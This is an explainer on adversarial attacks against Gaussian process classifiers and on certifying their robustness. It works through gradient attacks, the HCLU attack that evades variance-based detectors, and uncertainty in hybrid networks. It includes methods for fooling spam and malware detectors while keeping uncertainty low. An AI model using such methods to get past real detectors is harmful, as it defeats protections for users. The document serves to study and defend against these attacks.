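# Adversarial attacks on Gaussian process classifiers and the certification of their robustness

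## How a Gaussian process classifier predicts, and what it means to attack or certify it

A Gaussian process classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email, and gives a probability for each decision. It also computes how closely the training data determine the prediction at a given input. This measure of uncertainty interested researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier gives them the wrong class. If the change also raised the model's uncertainty, a user could spot the tampering. Some researchers have tested this idea by building attacks, while others have proved limits on how far a prediction can move when the input changes, and both use the same few formulas.

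### The prior, the kernel and the posterior

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on the subject, define it through finite samples: pick any finite set of inputs, and the function's values there follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function, usually zero, and a kernel determine the whole process. The kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. Much of the work on attacks uses the RBF kernel, also known as the squared exponential:

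k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

Here s² is the prior variance and ℓ is the length-scale. The function's values at two inputs one length-scale apart have a correlation of about 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at three length-scales. Rasmussen and Williams describe the length-scale as roughly the distance one has to move before the function's value can change significantly. *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) explains why extreme length-scales make the model useless. With a tiny length-scale, all training points count as far apart and the model overfits, while with a huge one, they all count as close together and it underfits.

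Training means conditioning this distribution on data. Write K for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k(x) for the vector of kernel values between a new input x and each training input, and y for the observed function values. If the observations carry no noise, the function's value at x has a Gaussian posterior with mean and variance

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

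The mean is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training input. The variance is its prior value s² minus an amount that depends on how close x is to the training inputs. The observed values y do not appear in the second formula, so in this setting the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie. Far from all of them, every entry of k(x) is close to zero, so the mean is close to zero and the variance is close to s².

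In a two-point example, the training inputs are −1 and +1, with targets −1 and +1, a length-scale of 1, a prior variance of 1 and no noise. The kernel value between the two inputs is exp(−2), or 0.135, and the mean at x is 1.157 × [k(x, 1) − k(x, −1)]. At x = 0.5, k(x, 1) is 0.882 and k(x, −1) is 0.325, so the mean is about 0.645 and the variance is 0.178.

### From latent values to class probabilities

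A classifier's training data contain labels but not values of the underlying function f. That function is therefore called latent, and μ(x) and σ²(x) are called the latent mean and latent variance. An S-shaped curve converts the latent value f(x) into a probability. With the common probit choice, the probability of class +1 is Φ(f(x)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

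Because of this conversion, the posterior is no longer Gaussian, and the integrals needed for a prediction have no exact solution. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, illustrate this with a single latent value that has a wide Gaussian prior, with a standard deviation of 5, and an observed label of +1. The label nearly rules out large negative values and has little effect on positive ones, so the posterior is lopsided, with its peak fairly near zero and its mass spread over positive values. With N training points, each label smoothly downweights half of an N-dimensional space.

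Practitioners therefore approximate the true posterior with a Gaussian. *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) uses the Laplace approximation, which centers the Gaussian at the posterior's peak and takes its covariance from the curvature there. The peak is a poor summary of a lopsided distribution, and Kuss and Rasmussen show that the resulting Gaussian lies too close to zero. As a result, the model systematically underestimates the size of the latent function, and its class probabilities are too cautious.

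Expectation propagation (EP) gives each label its own Gaussian factor and updates the factors one at a time. At each step it replaces one factor with the exact term for that label, computes the resulting mean and variance, and then adjusts the Gaussian factor to reproduce them. This works surprisingly well for such a skewed posterior. Kuss and Rasmussen sampled from a 767-dimensional Gaussian with all negative values cut away and found that the distribution of a single coordinate still looked very nearly Gaussian, although the peak of the whole distribution remained at zero.

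Nickisch and Rasmussen measured the difference on a toy problem with two oppositely labelled training points. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the approximation and the true posterior, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.557 for Laplace and 0.118 for EP. The best possible Gaussian also had 0.118. Their overall advice was to use EP almost always, unless computing time is very short.

Sparse methods address the cost of a large dataset, for which the N-by-N matrix becomes unwieldy. They summarise the training data by a small set of inducing points. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, observe that all these approximations lead to equations of one form:

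μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ t and σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ S k(x)

Only the vector t and the matrix S change from method to method. In the noise-free case above, t is K⁻¹y and S is K⁻¹. An attack or defense written for the general form therefore applies to every approximation. However, two models trained on the same data, one with Laplace and one with EP, can still respond differently to the same altered input.

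Once the posterior is Gaussian, the probit link gives the class probability in closed form:

p(x) = Φ( μ(x) / √(1 + σ²(x)) )

With a logistic curve, or with more than two classes, the corresponding integral generally has no closed form.

In the two-class case the sign of the latent mean alone decides the class. The latent variance appears only in the denominator, where it pulls the probability towards 0.5 without ever pushing it across. Confidence, meaning the probability of the chosen class, thus mixes two quantities. Applying the probit formula to the two-point example, with the targets treated as regression values for simplicity, gives these figures:

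| Input x | Latent mean | Latent variance | Probability of class +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.645 | 0.178 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.352 | 0.50 |
| −0.1 | −0.140 | 0.344 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 1.000 | 0.50 |

The inputs 0 and 4 have practically the same probability for unrelated reasons. At 0 the two training points pull equally hard in opposite directions. At 4 there is hardly any evidence, and the model has gone back to its prior. Someone who looked only at the probability could not tell these cases apart, whereas the latent variance separates them at once. High confidence does not guarantee low variance either: a latent mean of 3 with a latent variance of 1 gives a probability of 0.98. (A real classifier would have only the signs of the targets to go on, so its variance at the training inputs would not drop to zero.)

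### The hope that uncertainty would give attacks away

In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) explained why latent variance might help detect adversarial inputs. Earlier statistical work had found that adversarial inputs follow a different distribution from ordinary ones, so Grosse and colleagues expected them to lie further from the training data than ordinary test inputs. With an RBF kernel, the latent variance is low near training data and rises away from it, so adversarial inputs should have a higher variance. A user could record the range of variances on clean data and reject any input outside it. The same reasoning extends to hybrid networks, which are neural networks with a GP output layer.

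The argument holds only if the altered input moves away from the data, which the definition of an adversarial example does not require. In the two-point example, the nearest inputs to 0.5 that receive the other class lie just to the left of 0, between the two training points. The variance there is about 0.35, which is twice its value at 0.5 but well below the value of 1 it approaches far from the data. Unaltered inputs near 0 have the same variance, so a threshold low enough to catch the attack would reject them too. One dimension is a poor guide to images with hundreds of pixels, so this example only gives a reason for doubt.

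### Distances, attackers and three standard attacks

"Changed slightly" needs a measure of size, and the literature mostly uses three. The L0 norm counts the changed features, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature. These norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. In a 28 by 28 pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L0 size of 784, an L2 size of 2.8 and an L-infinity size of 0.1, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 on all three. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little unless it states the norm and the size of the change.

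Together these define the perturbation region T, the set of inputs that an attacker may reach from a given test input. With a limit of 0.1 in the L-infinity norm, T is a box that extends 0.1 on either side of the test input in every feature. Patanè and colleagues allow T to be any closed and bounded set that contains the test input, so it can also describe an attacker who controls only some of the features.

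Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input feature. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the altered input on a different model, perhaps a neural network trained on the same task, and relies on it to fool the target too. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account, including any detector. Adaptive attacks matter most for an uncertainty alarm, because an attacker who knows about the alarm can look for inputs that change the class and keep the variance low. Grosse and colleagues tested transfer and white-box attacks, and wrote that adaptive attackers would need more research. They also noted that many earlier defences relied on hidden assumptions, which more elaborate attacks later broke.

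Three attacks, all first developed against neural networks, recur throughout the experiments.

- The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the model's output and moves every feature by the same fixed amount, up or down according to the gradient's sign. It takes a single step, which makes it cheap and naturally suited to an L-infinity limit.
- The Jacobian saliency method also starts from the gradient, but it alters only the most influential feature and then repeats the calculation. It continues until the class changes or the number of altered features reaches a cap, so it tends to keep the L0 size small.
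- The Carlini-Wagner attack treats the task as an optimisation problem and searches over many iterations for a small change that still produces the wrong class. It comes in versions for the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Patanè and colleagues call a classifier adversarially robust at a test input, with respect to T, if it assigns the same class to every point of T. A single counterexample therefore proves that the classifier is vulnerable at that input, however crude the attack that found it. An unsuccessful attack does not prove robustness, because it examines only some of the infinitely many points in T and may have missed a counterexample.

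In the two-point example, the model puts x = 0.5 in class +1. If an attacker can move this input by up to 0.6, T runs from −0.1 to 1.1. An attacker who tries only 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 will fail, because all three stay in class +1. The classifier is still vulnerable, because the probability of class +1 at −0.1 is 0.45. If the limit is 0.4 instead, T runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Every point in this interval is closer to the training input at +1 than to the one at −1, so the latent mean is positive throughout and no attack can succeed. This argument is a certificate, a proof that no input in a stated set changes the prediction by more than a stated amount.

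Real models have no such shortcut, so the proof has to be computed. Patanè and colleagues note that it is enough to know the lowest and highest values that each class probability takes in T. With two classes, if the lowest probability of the original class is above 0.5, T contains no adversarial example. No general method finds that minimum exactly, but it can be bounded from above and below. The probability of the original class at any point in T is an upper bound on the minimum, so every attempted attack supplies one. A certificate needs a lower bound, which has to be derived mathematically from the mean and variance over the whole region.

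If the lower bound is above 0.5, the input is certified. If the upper bound is below 0.5, an adversarial example has already been found. When 0.5 falls between the two, neither a failed certificate nor a failed attack settles whether the input is robust. Algorithms can then tighten the bounds by splitting T into smaller pieces.

A certificate holds only for one trained model, including any approximation it uses, and for one region T around one test input, so it does not cover an attacker who can make larger changes to that input. It also guarantees only that the predicted class stays the same, so if the classifier gets the original input wrong, it assigns the same wrong class to every point in T.

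## How gradient attacks on Gaussian process classifiers are computed

An attacker with full access to a classifier has to decide which features to change and in which direction. For small changes, the gradient gives both. In a neural network, software computes the gradient by working backwards through the layers. In a Gaussian process classifier, the latent mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, and its gradient can be derived in a line or two of algebra.

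### The gradient of the latent mean

Write xᵢ for the i-th training input and tᵢ for its entry in the weight vector t. The latent mean is then

μ(x) = Σᵢ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

and x enters only through the kernel. For the RBF kernel, the derivative of k(x, xᵢ) with respect to x is the kernel value times (xᵢ − x)/ℓ², so

∇μ(x) = Σᵢ tᵢ × (xᵢ − x)/ℓ² × k(x, xᵢ)

Each training input contributes a vector to this sum. The vector points from x towards the training input if the weight is positive, and away from it if the weight is negative. Its length is zero when x is at the training input, reaches its maximum when x is one length-scale away, and shrinks quickly beyond that. Moving x in the direction of the sum raises the latent mean, and moving it in the opposite direction lowers the mean.

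Grosse and colleagues write the weights as t = K⁻¹y, with the labels −1 and +1 as y. That is the noise-free regression formula, which treats each label as if someone had measured the latent function there. The Laplace approximation gives different weights, t = K⁻¹m, where m holds the latent values at the peak of the posterior. At the peak the slope of the log posterior is zero, and it follows from the equations in Kuss and Rasmussen that K⁻¹m equals the gradient of the log likelihood. With the probit link this becomes

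tᵢ = yᵢ φ(mᵢ) / Φ(yᵢmᵢ)

where φ is the standard normal density. Every weight now has the sign of its label, which K⁻¹y does not guarantee. The size depends on how comfortably the model fits the point: a training input with a latent value of 2 on the correct side gets a weight of about 0.06, while one with a latent value of 0 gets 0.80. Training points near the decision boundary therefore have the most influence on the gradient. Nickisch and Rasmussen give the form K⁻¹m for any Gaussian approximation, so for expectation propagation only m changes.

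In the two-point example, the regression weights are −1.157 and +1.157, and the Laplace weights are about −0.53 and +0.53. Using the Laplace weights shrinks the gradient by more than half but doesn't change its direction anywhere, and the boundary stays at 0. With real data, the weights do not all shrink by the same factor, so the two formulas can give different gradient directions for some features, and an attacker should therefore take the weights from the fitted model.

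### When the attacker can ignore the variance

The class probability depends on the latent variance as well. With z = μ/√(1 + σ²), the chain rule gives its full gradient:

∇p = φ(z) × [ ∇μ / √(1 + σ²) − μ ∇σ² / (2(1 + σ²)^(3/2)) ]

The variance affects the direction of this gradient only through the second term, which is multiplied by μ and so is zero at the decision boundary. The sign of μ decides the class, so an attacker who only wants a different label can use the latent mean alone. Grosse and colleagues explain this in an appendix, and their attacks use only the mean.

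The latent variance matters once the attacker wants the wrong answer to come with high confidence. A probability of 95% requires a latent mean of 1.64 in absolute value if the variance is zero, 2.33 if it is 1, and 8.2 if it is 24. Far from the training data the mean also shrinks towards zero, so the attacker cannot achieve high confidence there. The attacker has to move the mean away from zero while staying close enough to the data to keep the variance low. The attacks in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) take this approach.

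### GPFGS: one step on every feature

Grosse and colleagues adapted two neural-network attacks to this gradient. Grosse later withdrew the paper because a modified attack could evade its uncertainty thresholds, but that problem does not affect the gradient formula. The first attack, GPFGS, is named after the fast gradient sign method and, like that method, changes every feature by ε in a single step, here using the sign of the latent mean's gradient.

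The two-point example has a single feature, so one can follow the whole attack by hand. At x = 0.5 the latent mean is 0.645 and the model predicts class +1. The training input at +1 contributes 1.157 × 0.5 × 0.882 to the gradient and the one at −1 contributes (−1.157) × (−1.5) × 0.325, for a total of about 1.07. Both contributions are positive because moving right brings x closer to the positive training point and farther from the negative one.

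The attacker moves left to lower the mean. If the slope stayed at 1.07, the mean would reach zero after a step of 0.645/1.07, or about 0.60, which ends at x = −0.10. But the slope steepens along the way, reaching 1.40 at x = 0, so the mean at x = −0.10 is about −0.14. The probability of class +1 has fallen from 0.72 to 0.45, which changes the label. This example shows how the attack works but not whether an imperceptible change would be enough, because the step covers 30% of the distance between the two training inputs.

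The direction of the step should depend on the input's class, but the published pseudocode always adds the sign of the gradient, which raises the latent mean. This is correct for inputs in class −1 but wrong for those in class +1. If the experiments ran the algorithm as printed, a large ε would push every input into class +1, and accuracy would level off at the share of that class in the test data. The reported figures look much like this. Accuracy settles at 51.0% for telling handwritten 1s from 9s, and at 35.0% on a spam dataset in which roughly 40% of the messages are spam. An attack that chose its direction by class might have lowered accuracy further, so these figures are weak evidence of a GP classifier's robustness.

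### GPJM: one feature at a time

The second attack, GPJM, carries the Jacobian saliency method over to the same gradient. It proceeds in a loop:

1. Compute the gradient of the latent mean at the current version of the input.
2. Set the entries for all features altered so far to zero, so that the attack cannot choose them again.
3. Find the feature with the largest remaining entry in absolute value, and push it to an extreme value in the direction of the sign. For a yes-or-no feature this amounts to adding or removing it.
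4. Stop if the class has changed, report failure if the number of altered features exceeds a preset cap, and otherwise return to step 1.

Recomputing the gradient each time matters, because every altered feature changes the distances to all training inputs and with them all the kernel values.

Grosse and colleagues ran GPJM on two pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, PDF files that may contain malware, and spam. They report the average percentage of features that successful attacks changed. The counts in the fourth column are these percentages multiplied by the number of features.

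| Task | Features | Average share changed | In features | Attempts that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 784 | 2.76% | about 22 | 69% |
| MNIST, 1 against 9 | 784 | 1.47% | about 12 | 0% |
| PDF malware | 1,223 | 2.02% | about 25 | 77% |
| Spam | 57 | 6.85% | about 4 | 28.8% |

These small averages exclude failed attacks. On 3 against 8, the 2.76% average covers fewer than a third of the images, presumably those that were easier to attack. Only the average for 1 against 9 covers the whole test set, and there changing a dozen pixels was enough. On an ordinary neural network, the Jacobian saliency method changed fewer features on three of the four tasks and almost never failed.

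The malware result has a further weakness. The computer could not invert the kernel matrix for this dataset, and the researchers had to use a pseudo-inverse, which is a substitute for matrices without a usable inverse. The weights, and therefore the gradient, are less trustworthy there. (The running text also puts the success rate at 27%, which implies a failure rate of 73%.)

### A surrogate for the latent variable model

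Some models have no convenient gradient. In a Gaussian process latent variable model (GPLVM), each example has a position in a low-dimensional space, and a GP maps these positions to the features of the data. "Latent" refers to the positions, not to the latent function of a GP classifier. Grosse and colleagues used 6 dimensions, or 32 for spam, and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the positions. An attacker needs to know how a change to the features moves the position, but the GP maps positions to features and is hard to invert.

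The attack replaces the missing map with a neural network that learns to predict an example's latent position from its features. This network has two hidden layers with half as many neurons as there are features. A second, much smaller network learns to assign classes to latent positions. Together they form an ordinary neural network with a gradient, so any attack on neural networks will run on it. The attacker then presents the altered inputs to the original GPLVM classifier. This makes it a transfer attack, even though the attacker uses knowledge of the target to build the surrogate.

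The surrogate was about as accurate as the original on most tasks, for example 99.2% versus 99.3% on 1 against 9, but it was less accurate on 3 against 8, at 94.4% versus 97.6%. The attack depends on gradients, which can differ even between models with similar accuracy. On 3 against 8, fast gradient sign examples with ε = 0.4 reduced the GPLVM classifier's accuracy to 90.3% when computed on the surrogate, and to 71.6% when computed on a plain neural network that had learned only the labels. Carlini-Wagner examples in the L2 norm reduced it much further, to 53.4% from the surrogate and 43.2% from the plain network. Across all the datasets, Grosse and colleagues found the surrogate's examples about as effective as those from other models, so the extra training brought no clear advantage. The surrogate networks were also hard to train, needing 7,000 iterations and careful starting values.

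### Iterated attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the signed step. It recomputes the gradient before each step and, if the step takes the input outside the perturbation region T, moves the input back to the nearest point in T. Unlike a single-step attack, PGD can therefore change direction as the gradient changes.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, can run PGD on GP classifiers built with the Python library GPy. A wrapper around the trained model supplies the predictions and gradients, and it works with any kernel but only for two classes. The toolbox's example notebook, *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy*, trains a classifier on 100 points that form two interlocking crescents, using an RBF kernel with a length-scale of 0.4 and the Laplace approximation. It then runs PGD on ten test points with a perturbation limit of 0.5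 and a step size of 0.2. Many of the attempts fail because, according to the notebook, the gradient leads them away from the boundary and away from the data, where the model falls back on a default class.

### Why an attack can fail on a vulnerable model

The two-point example shows how this happens. A test input at x = 1.5 lies to the right of both training points. Its latent mean is 0.97 and the gradient there is −0.38, so the mean falls as the input moves further right, returning towards its prior value. An attacker who wants a lower mean therefore moves the input away from both training points. With a limit of 2, T runs from −0.5 to 3.5, and PGD in small steps ends at 3.5, where the probability of class +1 is about 0.51. The classifier has lost nearly all its confidence but still predicts class +1, and more steps would not help because the input is already at the edge of T. T does contain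 adversarial examples, since every point between −0.5 and 0 is assigned to class −1, but they lie in the opposite direction.

Patanè and colleagues found the same failure in a trained model. They compared GPFGS with their own bounding method on inputs from a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, MNIST, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing. Their method found adversarial examples in every case they show. For one synthetic point, the gradient pointed the wrong way, so GPFGS could not succeed at any step size. Patanè and colleagues attribute the failures of GPFGS to its linear approximation, which is inaccurate where the latent function curves strongly.

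Curvature also means that a larger step can be less effective than a smaller one. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.3 can also change it by only 0.1, so real vulnerability cannot shrink as the limit grows. But in Grosse and colleagues' experiments on 3 against 8, accuracy under GPFGS rose from 92.6% at ε = 0.1 to 95.4% at ε = 0.3, then fell to 50.4% at ε = 0.4. Some images that were misclassified after the smaller step must have been classified correctly after the larger one. The 95.4% therefore overstates the model's robustness to changes of up to 0.3.

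The gradient can also become too small to use. Suppose the length-scale in the two-point example is 0.1 instead of 1. By symmetry the boundary stays at 0, so an input at 0.5 is still 0.5 away from it, but the gradient there drops from 1.07 to about 0.0002. The linear estimate of the step needed to change the class also becomes useless, at 0.02 instead of the true 0.5. With so short a length-scale, each training point affects only its immediate surroundings, so the slope at a test input is hardly any guide to where the other class lies.

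GPFGS works better with small gradients than most attacks do because it uses only their signs, but it fails when the numbers are too small for the computer to store. At 40 length-scales from the nearest training input, the kernel value is exp(−800), which standard double precision rounds to zero. The computed gradient and its sign are then also zero, so the attack does not change the input.

Transfer attacks are a way to check whether a poor attack result comes from the gradient or from a robust model. On the spam data, with ε = 0.1, Grosse and colleagues report that GPFGS examples computed on a GP classifier left GP accuracy at 35.6%. Fast gradient sign examples computed on an ordinary neural network, without access to the GP's gradient, reduced it to 7.0%.

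## Experiments with attacks that target uncertainty

In 2017 Grosse and colleagues proposed a detector that accepted an input only if its latent variance fell inside a 95% interval computed on clean data. They tested it against attacks designed only to cause a wrong label. A year later, the same four researchers built an adaptive attack that also keeps the variance low.

### The HCLU attack

In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, they call the result a high-confidence-low-uncertainty (HCLU) example. Starting from an input x, the attacker looks for the change δ that

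minimises |δ|₂

subject to confidence in the wrong class > 0.95 at x + δ

and σ²(x + δ) ≤ σ²(x)

The condition on the variance compares the altered input with its own original, so the attacker does not need to know the detector's threshold. If the original passes an upper limit on variance, the altered input passes it too, wherever the defender has set that limit. (A detector that also rejects unusually low variances could still catch some HCLU examples.)

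The two-point example shows why such inputs can exist. At x = 0.5, the model gives class +1 a probability of 0.72, with a latent variance of 0.178. Moving the input to −0.5 reverses the sign of the latent mean, so the model now gives class −1 a probability of 0.72. The variance stays the same because it depends only on the distances to the two training inputs, and the move swaps those distances. No variance threshold can therefore accept 0.5 and reject −0.5. The variance rises to 0.352 along the way, at x = 0, but the defender receives only the final input. If the attacker stopped just past the boundary, the final input would have a variance near 0.352.

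In this example the condition on the variance costs the attacker nothing. The nearest input to 0.5 at which class −1 reaches a probability of 0.72 is −0.5 itself, where the variance has already come back down. A confident GP prediction requires nearby training data, which also keep the variance low. (The 95% condition is out of reach here, since with only two training points the confidence never exceeds about 0.85.)

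### What the HCLU experiments found

The researchers attacked GP classifiers on the two pairs of MNIST digits, the spam data and the PDF malware data. In the 2019 revision of the paper, they used 750 training samples and solved the problem with L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient-based optimiser. Every attack succeeded, although the confidence often stopped near 0.948, a shortfall from the required 0.95 that hardly matters in practice. L-BFGS-B on its own handles only upper and lower limits on each variable, so the researchers probably imposed the two conditions as penalties, which can leave a condition slightly violated.

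On 3 against 8, the average change per feature was 0.029 without the uncertainty condition and 0.030 with it, so meeting the condition took very little extra change. The condition was still not redundant. Grosse and colleagues noted in the first version of the paper, from December 2018, that examples optimised for confidence alone often had a higher variance than their originals.

The first version gives results for each task, including how the same examples affected an ordinary neural network and a Bayesian neural network (BNN), which has a probability distribution over its weights. Both networks were more than 90% accurate on clean data for every task.

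| Task | Total change | Change per feature | Success against the GP | Network's accuracy | BNN's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 1 against 9 | 47.4 | 0.060 | 100% | about 1% | about 5% |
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 23.4 | 0.030 | 93% | about 20% | about 20% |
| PDF malware | 39.5 | 0.032 | 100% | about 1% | about 5% |
| Spam | 0.64 | 0.011 | 100% | about 10% | about 10% |

The paper labels the total changes as L2 norms, but they cannot be, because no change to a 784-pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1 has an L2 norm above 28. The formula printed in the paper adds up the absolute changes instead. By that formula, a total of 23.4 over 784 pixels averages 0.030 per pixel, which matches the figure in the revision. The third column of the table is calculated the same way for the other tasks.

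The examples therefore transfer well to models that were not used to compute them, and the 2019 revision also reports transfer to other GP classifiers. The BNN misclassified many of the HCLU examples with high confidence, so its uncertainty estimate would not have exposed them. Transfer from an ordinary network to the GP worked less well. Raising the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack on the network did not increase the GP's confidence in the resulting examples, and the GP's latent mean stayed around the level of clean inputs that it misclassifies.

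Grosse withdrew the 2017 detector paper on 3 January 2019 because of the modified attack, HCLU. In a 2022 workshop talk, *On the Limitations of Bayesian Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, she called Bayesian confidence and uncertainty measures "easy to fool" once the attacker adapts the optimisation.

### How far the conclusion reaches

The 2019 revision concludes that such measures "cannot be used as a defense". The 2018 version made the narrower claim that uncertainty thresholds work against attackers who do not know about them, and compared this to security by obscurity. The experiments support the narrower claim well. A detector that relies only on an upper variance limit cannot detect an input that satisfies the HCLU conditions.

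These experiments do not fully support the stronger statement, mainly because the attack has no limit on δ. It looks for the smallest change that meets both conditions, but accepts a change of any size. Without a limit, an attacker can beat any classifier by turning a 9 into a genuine 1, which a good model should classify as a 1 with low uncertainty. A success rate of 100% therefore means little without the size of the changes. The transfer results have the same weakness. Every competent classifier would change its answer if an image had moved most of the way to the other class, and transfer was strongest on 1 against 9, where the average change per pixel was twice that on 3 against 8. Grosse and colleagues inspected the altered digits and found that they still resembled the original class. This is reasonable evidence for the images they show, but it does not replace a success rate at a fixed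 limit.

Resemblance is the wrong test for the malware data. Most of the features are yes-or-no properties of a PDF file, but the optimisation problem, as written, allows fractional values. An attacker would still have to build a working file with the required features.

All four tasks have two classes, and the only uncertainty measure is the latent variance. More classes would probably help the attacker, who could then choose the nearest wrong one. More training data could help or hinder the attacker, because it lowers the variance around both genuine inputs and the attacker's targets.

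### Feature collapse in hybrid networks

An attacker can also exploit the feature layers of a hybrid network. These layers turn the input x into a feature vector h(x), and the GP computes its kernel from these features. The GP's variance therefore measures how far h(x) lies from the features of the training data. Two different inputs with the same features get the same mean and variance.

Suppose that inputs have two coordinates, that the training inputs are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and that the network has learned to drop the second coordinate because it did not help to separate the classes. An input at (1, 50) is then indistinguishable from the training input (1, 0), and without noise the GP gives it a variance of zero. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this "feature collapse", and proposes a constraint on the network as a remedy:

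L₁ |x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L₂ |x − x′|

The left-hand inequality prevents collapse, because inputs that are far apart must keep some distance between their features. The right-hand inequality makes the network smooth and directly limits what an attacker can do. If L₂ is 2 and the nearest features with a different class are 4 units away, no change to the input shorter than 2 can alter the class. Both inequalities matter for security, because an attacker can exploit a network whose features barely move when the input changes a lot, or one in which a small change to the input moves its features to those of another class.

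### SNGP and DUE

Two well-known hybrid networks use this idea. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) of Liu and colleagues replaces the network's last layer with an approximate GP. *URL* (2023), a benchmark of uncertainty estimates, gives its formulas:

φ(x) = cos(W h(x) + b)

mean = φ(x)ᵀβ and variance = φ(x)ᵀ (I + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(x)

W and b are drawn at random and then fixed, β is learned, and Φ holds the vectors φ for all the training inputs. The variance is low in directions that many training inputs share. If φ(x) has length 1, equals the vectors of n training inputs and is orthogonal to all the others, the variance is 1/(1 + n), or 0.01 for n = 99. An attacker who wants low uncertainty has to move φ(x) toward such a direction, and can use the gradient of the formula to do so.

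By default, SNGP uses the variance to rescale the mean scores before it converts them to probabilities. It uses the same variance for every class, so rescaling changes the confidence but not the predicted class, much as in the two-class probit model. Lowering the variance therefore helps an attack that maximises the final confidence of a wrong class.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single model. SNGP matches an ensemble of networks on calibration and on detecting unfamiliar inputs, while needing close to the computation of one network. The survey also notes that SNGP does not capture the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the different solutions training could have reached.

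DUE, the method from the 2021 feature-collapse paper, combines constrained features with a sparse GP based on inducing points. In a test without adversarial attacks, it distinguished CIFAR-10 images, which show animals and vehicles, from photographs of house numbers better than other single-pass methods did.

SNGP controls distances through spectral normalisation, which caps how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. The guarantee this gives weakens as the network gets deeper. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input. If that correction changes at most c times as fast as the input, with c below 1, the layer multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. For c = 0.5 and ten layers, the overall factor can be anywhere from about 0.001 to about 58. Typical distances may be preserved much better than these worst-case bounds suggest, but an attacker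 looks for the worst cases.

Even perfect distance preservation would not stop an attacker from keeping the variance low. A GP that works directly on the inputs is the special case h(x) = x, where both constants equal 1 and feature collapse is impossible, and the HCLU attack succeeded against that kind of model. A hybrid whose network caused no distortion would have the same weakness as an ordinary GP, because an attacker can keep the variance low by moving the input towards training data of another class.

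Nobody seems to have published an adaptive attack on SNGP. The closest evidence concerns DUQ, a related neural network without a GP. DUQ learns one central point per class in feature space and measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest one, using an RBF kernel. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* that this makes the attacker's task easier, because moving the features towards the centre of the wrong class both changes the prediction and lowers the uncertainty, with no additional perturbation. The same reasoning makes an HCLU-style attack on SNGP or DUE plausible, but only an experiment would show how large a perturbation it needs.

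### Gaps in dropout uncertainty

Most other experiments of this kind use neural networks with no GP layer. A common way to estimate such a network's uncertainty is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times on the same input, switching off a random selection of units each time, and measures how much the outputs differ.

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) compares two summaries of these runs. Predictive entropy, the entropy of the average prediction, is high whenever that prediction is spread across classes. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual runs, so it is high only when the runs give confident but conflicting predictions. If one run gives a class 99% and another gives it 1%, the predictive entropy is 0.69 and the mutual information is 0.64. If both runs give 50%,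 the predictive entropy is still 0.69 but the mutual information is zero.

Mutual information can never exceed the predictive entropy, so an attack that causes a confident mistake also keeps both measures fairly low. In a two-class problem, for example, 95% confidence in the wrong class means an entropy of about 0.20 nats, so the mutual information can be no higher than that. High confidence does not limit the latent variance of a GP in the same way, because a large latent mean can produce high confidence even when the variance is high. The HCLU problem therefore needs a separate condition on the latent variance.

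To find out where dropout fails, Smith and Gal compressed MNIST into a two-dimensional map, turned points on the map back into images, and measured the network's uncertainty for each. They found holes, regions where the images were nonsense but the network was confident. The network classified one meaningless shape as a 2 with high confidence. Smith and Gal suspect that dropout explores only one of many plausible settings of the weights, and a small ensemble of dropout networks did close some of the holes. A GP with an RBF kernel on the raw inputs has no such holes far from the data, but HCLU examples exploit regions near the data, so closing the holes would not stop them.

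Smith and Gal also tested detection on photographs of cats and dogs, using three attacks designed only to change the predicted label. The table gives their results for a perturbation limit of 5. AUC is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Attacks that changed the label | AUC, entropy | AUC, mutual information |
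| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient method | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Basic iterative method | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative method | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

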